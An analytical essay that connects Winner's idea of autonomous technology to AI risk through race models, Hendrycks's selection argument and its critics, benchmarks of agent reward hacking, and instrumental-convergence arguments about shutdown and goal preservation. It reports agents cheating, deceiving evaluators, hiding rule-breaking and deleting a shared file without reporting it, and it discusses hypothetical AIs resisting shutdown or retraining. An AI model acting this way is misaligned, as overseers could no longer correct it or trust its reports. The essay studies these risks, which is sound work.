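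Moltke seems to have been wrong. Barbara Tuchman, the historian whose account Winner uses, cites evidence that the army could have stopped. But the Kaiser had no way of knowing this, so he was as helpless as if Moltke had been right. The example also supports Melman, who said that men are captives only of other men, because it was a general who refused the order.

There was no such refusal in the American bombing of North Vietnam. In 1966 analysts working for the Pentagon concluded that the bombing had "no measurable direct effect" on the North's ability to support the war in the South. The armed forces had been counting the roads and bridges they destroyed, but had no good way to tell whether this brought them closer to winning. The analysts then recommended a barrier of electronic sensors, which would need continual improvement because they expected the North Vietnamese to overcome it in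 time.

When such a system does something terrible, it is hard to find anyone to hold responsible. After American soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai in 1968, Lieutenant William Calley argued in his defence that he was only a small part of the army, while his superiors said they had not known what was going on. Winner observes that being close to the killing and being far from it had both become excuses.

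Winner applies the same point to AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, had written that a programmer might set up an evolving program without understanding its limits, and so would not deserve full credit or full responsibility for what it did. Winner asks, "What is to stop an incomprehensible program from developing a lethal edge?" His question is very close to the modern worry about AI, but he is mainly concerned that nobody would be answerable for the harm. He doesn't suggest that the program might have reasons of its own to cause it.

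### Are these organisations just pursuing their interests?

An obvious objection is that Winner has described people pursuing their own interests. NASA's engineers wanted to keep their jobs, oil companies wanted profits and generals wanted bigger budgets. If self-interest explains what they did, the idea of autonomous technology is unnecessary, and it may even help those people avoid blame.

Organisations with very little machinery do the same things. The March of Dimes, an American charity, began as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects when a vaccine arrived. Winner could reply that he counts organisations as technology whenever people design them rationally to produce something. But his theory would then be about organisations in general, whether or not they use machines.

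Winner took up a broader version of the objection in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), an essay for the journal *Daedalus*. Critics often say that the social or economic system around a technology matters, not the technology itself. Winner agrees that this is a useful corrective to people who think technology develops entirely by its own logic. But he says that, "taken literally", it implies that technical things don't matter at all. Once we knew which powerful people were behind a machine, we would have nothing more to learn from the machine itself.

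Winner gives a better reply when he asks what happens if the people in charge are replaced. If their interests explain everything, new people with different interests should get different results. His test case is the Russian Revolution. Lenin wanted to abolish classes, let workers run industry and eventually end the division of labour. He also wanted the most advanced industry available, including the Taylor system, an American method of analysing workers' movements and cutting out the unnecessary ones. He thought the workers could take over these methods as neutral tools. But he agreed with Engels that factories and railways need subordination, and the new factories had managers and specialists much like the old ones. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had achieved industrial growth and military strength, but in Winner's judgment it had "failed miserably" at its distinctively communist goals.

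The Soviet case doesn't isolate the effect of technology. Winner himself says that war, economic crisis and the leaders' personalities played a part. Soviet officials also soon had privileges to protect, so one could argue that a new ruling class was pursuing its interests like the old one. Winner would answer that people's interests come partly from the technologies they rely on, so an official who runs a steel plant comes to want whatever keeps it running.

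Self-interest is enough to explain why organisations push for more money and power, and Winner's theory adds little to that explanation. It is more useful for explaining why everyone else gives in. A country may not need a new bomber, but the aircraft companies need the contract and whole cities depend on the companies, so voters and politicians come to want the bomber too. Self-interest does not explain the Skolt case very well, because no powerful group planned what happened to the herders.

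### Technology as legislation

Ellul expected techniques to merge into one system, coordinated by the state and a small elite of technicians, but Winner thinks the large systems are strong enough to resist this, so they mostly put pressure on the state, rather than the reverse. He also does not think a technical elite is necessary, because a senator who knows nothing about engineering still knows that his voters want jobs and electricity, and will vote much as an engineer would.

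They also disagree about what autonomy is. Ellul treats it as a characteristic of modern technique as such, while Winner treats it as a political condition that arose because people built particular systems and then stopped paying attention to them. He calls this "somnambulism (rather than determinism)" and compares it to the American founders sleeping through the Constitutional Convention of 1787. He reads Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* in the same way, as a story in which the creature is harmless at first and the disaster begins when Victor Frankenstein runs away from it.

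The comparison with a constitution is central to the book. Laws determine what people may and must do, and technologies often have the same effect. A suburb built without pavements, for example, discourages walking as well as a by-law would, even though no council voted to discourage it. Winner says that technology already *is* legislation, so citizens should debate it as they would a law, before anyone builds it. Most reformers say instead that technology needs legislation, meaning rules to limit its risks and share out its costs. Since different technologies suit different kinds of society, people could also write the legislation Winner describes differently, by choosing other technologies.

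Winner suggests some principles for doing so. The people a technology will affect should help plan it and be able to understand it without being experts. The technology should be easy to change and should not make them too dependent. These aims can conflict. A village with its own generator may understand its electricity supply better than a village on the national grid, but it will be in the dark when the generator fails. Winner doesn't say how to settle such conflicts, and he admits that all the proposals he knows of look trivial beside the problem.

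### Luddism as a way of finding out

Winner thinks nobody yet knows how to write better technological laws, because nobody really knows what the present ones do. He therefore proposes "epistemological Luddism", which means taking a system apart, or doing without it for a while, to learn what it was doing. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, which Winner doesn't want anyone to do. In his account, they objected to a machine unless it improved both the cloth and the work.

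A group of people might agree to live without cars, televisions or telephones for a time. They would record what they missed, then decide whether they wanted each technology back and on what terms. A school or a factory could disconnect part of its own system in the same way. Winner thinks the most important experiments would be to leave a system unrepaired when it breaks down and look for something different. Nordmann, a philosopher who takes up Winner's image of sleepwalking, agrees that people need an experience of this kind to wake them.

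The method has a flaw that Winner doesn't discuss. A family that gives up its telephone for a month learns what it is like to be without one while everyone else has one. It misses invitations and annoys its friends, and may conclude that telephones are indispensable. It learns very little about life in a town where nobody has a telephone and people visit each other instead. To learn about that, the whole town would have to give up its telephones.

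The risk also grows with the importance of the system. A town can safely go without television for a month, but it can't turn off its water to see what happens. By Winner's own account, the systems people can't safely switch off have the most power over them, and those are the hardest to study with his method.

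## The case that rivalry drives AI developers and selects AI systems

AI companies and states are in much the same position as the family that gives up its telephone alone. Each might be willing to slow down and take more care, but only if the others did too.

Rivalry can lead to danger by changing what competitors do (a race) or which competitors remain (selection). Suppose the lorry drivers in a region end up working dangerously long shifts. Each haulage firm may have lengthened its shifts because the others did, or the firms that always had long shifts may have charged less, won the contracts and bought up their competitors' lorries.

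Racing and selection call for different remedies. Firms in a race could agree on a maximum shift length, and most would be glad to. The agreement would do much less against selection, because a new firm that never signed it could still undercut everyone who did.

### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

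Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. (Armstrong and colleagues write this gap as Δ.) If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. The second team therefore compares two results:

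- If it overtakes, it succeeds with a probability of almost s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it.
- If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the second team.

The trailing developer has no reason to overtake as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D is at least e. When D is smaller than e, the chance of disaster is 1 − D/e.

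Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4. If enmity is 1, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, it can maintain 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. The risk falls because the teams dislike each other less, as their skill is the same in both cases.

Both teams would prefer complete safety in the second case, because the leader would get 1 instead of 0.8 and its rival would get 0.5 instead of 0.4. But if the leader chose complete safety, the rival could cut its own safety level to just under 0.6, win, and get almost 0.6. As with the concert audience, a promise is not enough, because each team would need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

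### What the teams know, and how many there are

The size of the lead matters as much as the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by only 0.1 faces a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculate an overall risk by assigning each team a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then averaging over all possible leads. The higher the maximum, the more skill counts relative to cutting corners. They also calculate the risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they know no team's capability, including their own.

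The table below puts numbers into their formulas, with enmity at 1 and the maximum capability at 2. It gives the chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here and, more surprisingly, so does knowing where the teams stand. A team that doesn't know its position gains only a small extra chance of winning by cutting safety, and it might have won anyway. But a leader that can see a rival just behind it has a definite reason to cut safety.

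Neither pattern always holds. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the risk is lower if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

The result about information poses a problem for AI policy. Developers can see from published test scores how close their rivals are, but they also need information about one another to check that everyone is keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. They put more hope in lowering enmity, for instance through joint projects.

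The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, teams compete once for a single prize, and precautions always slow a team down. A real company sells one product after another, and customers may well pay more for one they trust. The model also assumes that teams know how to make AI safe, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety and achieve it. A real developer might lack that knowledge and build something dangerous even without rivals.

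Still, the model shows how sensible people can make a disaster likely even when they all fear it. It also shows that a race isn't always dangerous, since a leader far enough ahead can be completely safe.

### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will decide which AI systems spread, and that the winners will tend to be bad for people. In the race model, by contrast, no one is eliminated, and the AI's only characteristic is its chance of going wrong.

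Biologists have long held that natural selection doesn't require genes or even living things. It requires three conditions, and Hendrycks thinks that AI systems will meet all of them:

- **Variation.** The systems differ. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught.
- **Retention.** Later systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy code and companies with weak designs imitate better ones.
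- **Differential fitness.** Some designs spread faster than others, because companies drop the agents that earn them less.

He illustrates this with a story in which companies first use AI agents to write emails and gradually let them make bigger decisions. People check the agents' work carefully at first, but after months without a mistake they stop, because checking costs money and their competitors have stopped too. They then give the agents vaguer goals, along with bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Eventually the agents help design the next agents, and people have little say in what those will be like.

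That story contains both a race and selection. In the race, companies stop checking because their competitors have stopped. Selection favors agents that will bend a rule, hide that they did, and make themselves hard to switch off, and these agents spread whether or not anyone wanted them.

Hendrycks calls these agents "selfish". In evolutionary biology the word describes effects, not feelings. A cuckoo chick that pushes the other eggs out of the nest is selfish in this sense, even though it doesn't understand what it is doing. For Hendrycks, a selfish AI is one whose behaviour helps it to spread with little regard for humans. But he also writes that such systems will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". That is a claim about what goes on inside them, and the evolutionary argument doesn't support it, because an agent could spread by flattering its users without having any motives.

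His main reason for expecting selfishness is that an agent with fewer constraints has more options. An agent willing to break the law will now and then find a profitable crime it can get away with, and a law-abiding agent will miss that profit.

People respond to what an agent is willing to do, and this weakens Hendrycks's argument. A bank known to cheat whenever it can get away with it will struggle to attract deposits, and companies may likewise pay extra for an agent that can't cheat them. The argument is strongest where customers can't tell which agents would cheat, or where someone other than the customer bears the harm.

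He also describes a happier scenario, in which one careful laboratory works out how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to build an alternative. He thinks this is highly improbable. It therefore wouldn't be enough for alignment researchers to learn how to build a safe AI, because if some developers build safe systems and others don't, he expects the unsafe ones to win.

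### How a small advantage adds up

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1 per cent of the AI agents in use will break rules when they expect to get away with it, and the rest are honest. In each round, the number of rule-breakers grows by 10 per cent and the number of honest agents by 5 per cent.

There is 1 rule-breaker for every 99 honest agents at the start, and each round this ratio grows by a factor of 1.10 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.048. To reach one for one, it has to grow 99-fold. That takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.048, or about 99 rounds. (It is a coincidence that both numbers are 99.)

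By then there are about 125 times as many honest agents as at the start. Every company that liked them could have kept them and bought more. The other kind now makes up half of the population only because it grew faster, so a company that looked at its own agents would see nothing wrong.

The change takes a century if companies replace their agents once a year, but less than two years if they do it every week. Hendrycks stresses the pace of replacement because people can copy and modify software far faster than animals breed.

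The gap between the growth rates matters too. If honest agents grew by 9 per cent a round, the rule-breakers would need about 500 rounds to reach half. If customers disliked rule-breakers enough to hold their growth to 4 per cent, their share would slowly shrink towards zero. Selection favours whichever kind grows faster, and we can't work out which kind that will be from the arithmetic alone.

### The comparison with domestic animals

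In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that selection currently favors well-behaved AI systems. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but so does dog breeding. In the wild, nobody decides which wolves breed, so the ones that fight for food and mates leave more cubs. Dogs descend from animals that people chose, often because they didn't bite.

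On this view, people choose which AI systems to copy and which to delete, much as they choose which dogs to breed. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that companies, regulators and customers all want systems that are obedient and helpful, even "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it. He says deception can evolve only if deceptive systems pass the trait on and outcompete honest ones over many generations, and he thinks the opposite is happening.

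The reply is a strong objection to Hendrycks, who infers selfishness from competition too readily. Fierce competition between dog breeders, for example, can produce very gentle dogs. But it is odd that Boudry includes "sycophantic" in his list of reassuring traits. A system that tells people their bad ideas are good is misleading them, and if it does so because users preferred earlier systems that flattered them, human choice has selected for a mild form of deception.

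Boudry and Friederich agree that their argument would fail if AI systems "went feral", reproducing without human control. Boudry expects this will probably happen at some point, by accident or on purpose, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He doesn't think it would be the end of the world, and compares feral AIs to computer viruses, which have been around for decades without doing truly catastrophic damage, because defenders keep adapting.

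### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" ones. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard for success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control. The researchers argue that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, "even in very simple systems".

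An early example is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, without anyone picking the winners. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of the parasites. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. An evolving AI might therefore become dangerous long before it was cleverer than people.

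This is close to what Boudry and Friederich had already said, since breeding corresponds to domestication and the ecosystem to the conditions in which animals go feral. Hendrycks claims that AI has reached the second stage, whereas Müller and his co-authors claim only that it may soon. But they also think that people can lose control while still breeding AI.

The main reason Müller and his co-authors give is that developers select AI systems for intelligence, which a system would need to deceive them or escape. Breeding a cow to give more milk, by contrast, doesn't make it better at opening gates. Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for decades, until no human can beat them, and the machines are as easy to control as ever. That is true, but a chess computer can only choose moves, so it couldn't interfere with its own replacement however well it played. An agent that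 writes software and runs other programs might be able to, so the chess example is weak evidence about the systems that worry Müller and his co-authors.

Many different parties also act as breeders of AI systems. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors point out that a company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals for skill at attack. Markets may reward whoever releases first. Even a buyer who would prefer a careful agent may take a reckless one if it is cheaper and a competitor has just bought it. A race can therefore steer selection, because rivalry among buyers changes which traits they choose.

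Boudry replies that this is still breeding, and that if people breed AI systems for bad purposes, the harm comes from those people, as the harm from cigarettes comes from tobacco companies. He adds that breeders who want different things produce different animals, which makes it less likely that all AI systems will turn out selfish.

He is right that such selection isn't blind, but Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't depend on blind selection. Deliberate choices can also do harm, as when a tobacco company plans its customers' addiction. The point about variety is better. If a bank, a games company and an army want different things from their agents, selection will favour different traits in each. It will favour the same trait everywhere only if that trait helps an agent whatever its buyer wants.

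### Can breeding produce deception?

The ability to appear good to people might help an AI system in any environment. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), by Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, examines this with a model in which AI systems design their own successors. People can't choose the designs, but they control reproduction by deciding how much computing power each system's successors get. This is a mathematical version of Boudry's domestication, except that domesticated animals don't design their offspring.

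In Harris's model, systems don't necessarily get better at earning computing power, because a system might design worse successors, which design worse ones still. So Harris also assumes that there is a limit to how successful any system can be, and that every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of successors just like itself, so that a good design doesn't get lost. Under these assumptions, he proves that the population moves towards the most successful designs it can reach.

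A system can succeed by deceiving the people who evaluate it. Suppose evaluators give computing power to systems that seem useful, and a system that can fool them gains 2 points. An honest system of quality 8 scores 8, while a deceptive system of quality 7 scores 9 and gets more successors. A deceptive system of quality 8 scores 10. Harris shows that when deception adds to the score in this way, selection favours both real ability and deception, so the evaluators get the more capable systems they wanted, along with more deceptive ones.

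This is the best answer to the domestication argument, because it assumes nearly everything that Boudry asks for. It depends on the assumption that deceiving the evaluators raises a system's score. If they catch most attempts and withdraw computing power in response, deception lowers the score and selection works against it. Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined tasks instead of relying on human judgment, but that would help only if the systems couldn't cheat on the tasks. His model also doesn't include AI systems communicating with each other or adjusting to how people behave.

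Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also argue, in *Reply to Boudry*, that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour because they can't understand how the systems work inside, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and "not without risk", but says it was equally true of dogs, which people bred for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because somebody usually sees when a dog bites, and one bad dog can't do much damage.

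Boudry also denies that current AI systems deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth whose wing markings look like eyes has descended from moths that survived because of the trick, but a language model that says something false usually gains nothing by it. That may be true of a single false answer in a conversation, but when developers test several versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, a trick that raises the score affects which version survives.

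Both sides want people to keep control of which AI systems reproduce, but it can be hard to tell whether people still have it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a program that takes an AI agent from an archive, uses a language model to rewrite it, tests the result and keeps the promising versions. Müller and his co-authors see it as "edging closer" to an ecosystem, while Boudry calls it plain breeding because people chose the coding tests that the agents have to pass. The two sides agree about how the program works but not about whether people still control which agents reproduce. This disagreement shows why Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds.

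Müller and his co-authors also warn that partial control may backfire. Unless control over reproduction is perfect, it will favour the systems best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Their reply to Boudry cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They say this copying isn't yet a result of evolution, but it does remove one of the obstacles to it.

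### How often do current systems cheat?

Most of this debate rests on analogies with animals, so measurements of actual AI systems are useful. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, or getting a good result by cheating instead of doing the task properly. The company gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reported the share of runs in which each model cheated.

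*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and reported nothing. A careless check would have counted this as a success because the space was free.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that several models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, were near the high end. The picture of many independent breeders fits these models best.

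The wide spread in cheating rates meets the first of Hendrycks's three conditions, variation. Some of the most capable AI agents rarely cheat, so cheating isn't an unavoidable result of making agents capable. But selection also requires that later models inherit the tendency to cheat and that models that cheat more spread faster. A single set of tests can't show either. Researchers would have to track cheating rates over several generations of models and check whether the models that cheat more gained users.

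The limited evidence doesn't clearly favour Hendrycks. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most successful AI companies, so their low cheating rates may mean that customers prefer honest agents, as Boudry would expect. Or successful companies may have more money to spend on training their models not to cheat. The rates could even be low because developers have learned what testers look for.

The spread doesn't fit a crude version of the race argument either, in which competition pushes everyone's standards down to the same low level. Google's own models vary enormously. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent, though they came out within a week of each other and from a company with the same rivals. Something other than the amount of competition must explain that difference, such as how Google trained each model or what it was for. (The rates also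 don't measure s in the race model, since most cheating on office tasks is a long way from a disaster.)

An earlier study by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a much narrower range of cheating rates. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of a task or broke an explicit rule. In tests of hacking skill, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted to cheat in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a report for Chinese readers. The institute thought the rate depended heavily on how developers had trained a model. The tasks and definitions were too different from those behind OpenAI's low rates in December for a comparison to show whether its models have improved.

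The British study does give some support to Harris's assumption. The models didn't always admit to cheating when the researchers asked, and reading their written reasoning didn't reveal every case. The institute warned against inferring an intention to deceive, but selection doesn't require one. If evaluators miss some of the cheating, a model that cheats may score higher than it deserves.

Cheating can also spread without anyone copying a model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 AI agents that could see their teammates' work. In the first round, before there was any work to see, 33 per cent of agents cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94 per cent did. Copying continued even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, with 34 per cent of agents still cheating.

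The habit also carried over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The method spreads from agent to agent without any change to the models, so a company could choose its model carefully and still end up with a great deal of cheating once its agents worked as a team.

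## The case that agents with different goals seek the same means

The argument from instrumental convergence could apply to a single capable agent with no rivals and very careful owners, whereas racing and selection both require competitors. Supporters of the argument try to show that almost any goal would give such an agent reasons to resist its owners.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro was the first to make the argument in full. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he aimed to show that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. In a March 2008 talk in Memphis, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

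The robot can't play chess if someone unplugs it, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to stay plugged in. It could also play more games by copying itself onto other machines, and better games with more computing power, and its goal gives it no reason to care whose computers it uses. Omohundro thought it would act "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even though nobody would have programmed it to fear death or be greedy. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, while adults in his audiences had stood up and shouted at him.

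Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them to be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom (2012) thinks in *The Superintelligent Will* that the word is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

Omohundro also had to explain why an AI system would pursue its goal so consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever without ending up better off. Competitors can exploit such inconsistent preferences for money, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them. A system that can inspect and change its own design might also remove weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro expected such a system to eventually maximise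 *expected utility*, which means scoring each possible outcome by how desirable it is to the system, weighting each score by the outcome's probability, and choosing the action with the highest total.

Bostrom is less sure that agents would make all their beliefs consistent. An agent that never bets loses little from a few inconsistent beliefs, and correcting them takes effort.

### Bostrom's list

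Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent machine's only final goal might therefore be to count the grains of sand on a beach. Its behaviour would still be partly predictable, because some means are useful for nearly every final goal. Bostrom lists five such means and concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

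Self-preservation is the simplest of these means. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists then, even if it doesn't value its own life. Because software can copy itself, it may have no reason to protect any particular machine as long as something with the same goal carries on.

Agents also have a reason to keep their final goals. Suppose a factory's AI system wants to make paperclips and its owners plan to retrain it to make staples. It would be content with staples once retrained, but it judges the plan by its current goal, and the plan leads to fewer paperclips. Bostrom thinks this reason is in a sense more basic than the reason to survive. He allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might get better deals if it came to value keeping its promises and others could verify this.

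Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If so, an agent that let its owners change its goal would not be making a mistake. The safety concern remains, though, because a system that chooses actions by forecasting how many paperclips they lead to will still tend to rank retraining low, whether or not it would be irrational to do otherwise.

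Better thinking is on the list because an agent that reasons well makes better decisions. However, thinking uses resources, and an agent with good advisers may not need to be clever. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. He thinks an agent would have the strongest reason to become more intelligent if it could become the first superintelligence and so shape the future as it liked.

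Agents have a reason to acquire resources because matter and energy can be turned into almost anything. Even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring them. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has already made them. It can't be certain that it counted correctly, so it could use more resources to keep checking. But it has a reason to do this only if checking doesn't interfere with anything else it cares about and it has nothing better to do. Bostrom also accepts that competition may limit the pursuit of resources, since an agent that starts late may find that others have taken everything within reach.

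### Better technology, and the resemblance to Ellul

The remaining item is better technology, which Bostrom describes as more efficient ways of turning given inputs into "valued outputs". It is the closest match to Ellul's technique in the literature on AI risk. Ellul thought people would keep searching for more efficient methods whatever their ends were, and Bostrom expects the same of agents with very different ends.

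The word "valued" makes a large difference, though, because for Bostrom what counts depends on the agent's final goal, while Ellul's automatism left out who decides what to count. The agent also has to consider what it would take to obtain a new technology, learn it and fit it in with what it already uses, so it may turn down a method that looks more efficient. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to people, so his account, unlike automatism, allows for good reasons to refuse a technology. Mechanical looms made more cloth for less money, but the handloom weavers who expected to lose their trade may have had good reasons to oppose them.

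Bostrom's list also includes protecting one's final goals. An agent that did this would not let its goals change to suit its means, which is the opposite of Winner's reverse adaptation. If both men are right, advanced AI systems would hold on to their goals more firmly than the people using those systems would hold on to theirs.

### Measuring power

Omohundro and Bostrom argue from examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove part of the case mathematically. They describe an environment as a set of states and the actions that move an agent between them. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the agent as much reward as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, so later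 rewards count for less. An agent with a γ close to 1 is very patient.

They then define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, with later rewards discounted, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front converts the total into something like a reward per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

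Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to a single permanent outcome, or carry on and then choose one of three other permanent outcomes. Give each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. The agent's power is the value, on average, of the best outcome it can still reach. That is ½ if it switches itself off, because only one outcome is left, and ¾ if it carries on, because it can choose the best of three.

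Now suppose that only the final outcome matters. The agent should switch itself off only if that outcome happens to be the best of the four, which it is one time in four. Carrying on is therefore best three times in four. If 999 outcomes were open instead of three, it would be best 999 times in 1,000. (The power of ¾ is an amount of reward and the three times in four is a probability, but the two numbers always agree when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.)

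The result holds for any four different rewards, not only for random values between 0 and 1. Rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1, for example, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 6 of these, being switched off gets the 10, and in the other 18, one of the outcomes the agent can reach by carrying on gets it. Turner and colleagues also count rearrangements of the rewards. They prove that, in environments that meet certain conditions, when one set of options contains a copy of another, most rearrangements favour the larger set or at least don't favour the smaller one.

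Their example is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops in one final state, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of others. For most reward functions, an optimal player who cares about long-run average reward therefore avoids dying immediately, even though most of those functions have nothing to do with the game's own score.

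The proof is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet understand when, or whether, agents that seek power in their sense would take it from anyone else.

### Counting sheep

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to the counting by replacing the single state of being switched off with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave, and it can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

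If Dreamland has nine states and carrying on still leads to three outcomes, then nine of the twelve outcomes are in Dreamland. By the same reasoning as before, we should expect the agent to go there three times in four. This would mean that engineers could make AI safe by adding enough imaginary states to Dreamland, which suggests that something is wrong with the counting.

A robot built to play chess surely has no reason to prefer one sheep to another, so nine ways of counting them are no better than one. But this judgment relies on knowing something about the robot's goal, and the theorem was meant to work without such knowledge. Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. We could learn about real AI systems from the rearrangements only if training could easily have produced them instead.

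This objection is weaker against Omohundro's informal argument than against the theorem. He claims that nearly all powerful AI systems would resist being switched off, and for this he needs only the goals people actually give to machines to favour survival, not most *possible* goals. People usually build machines to get something done, which a machine can't do once it has been switched off.

### How strong is the bias?

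In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. If Sia faces a single decision with only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, she is more likely to prefer some than others, but these are mostly not the ones on Bostrom's list.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. A gamble among many outcomes mixes good ones with bad ones, so its value is usually middling. The value of a guaranteed outcome is more often extreme, so it is more likely to be either the best option or the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples with three options, the chances of Sia choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

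She is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose that if she keeps them she can choose freely between two prizes, and if she changes them she will certainly choose the first. Gallow lets her care about the change itself as well as the prize, so she is comparing the better of two outcomes with a third. If all three are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.

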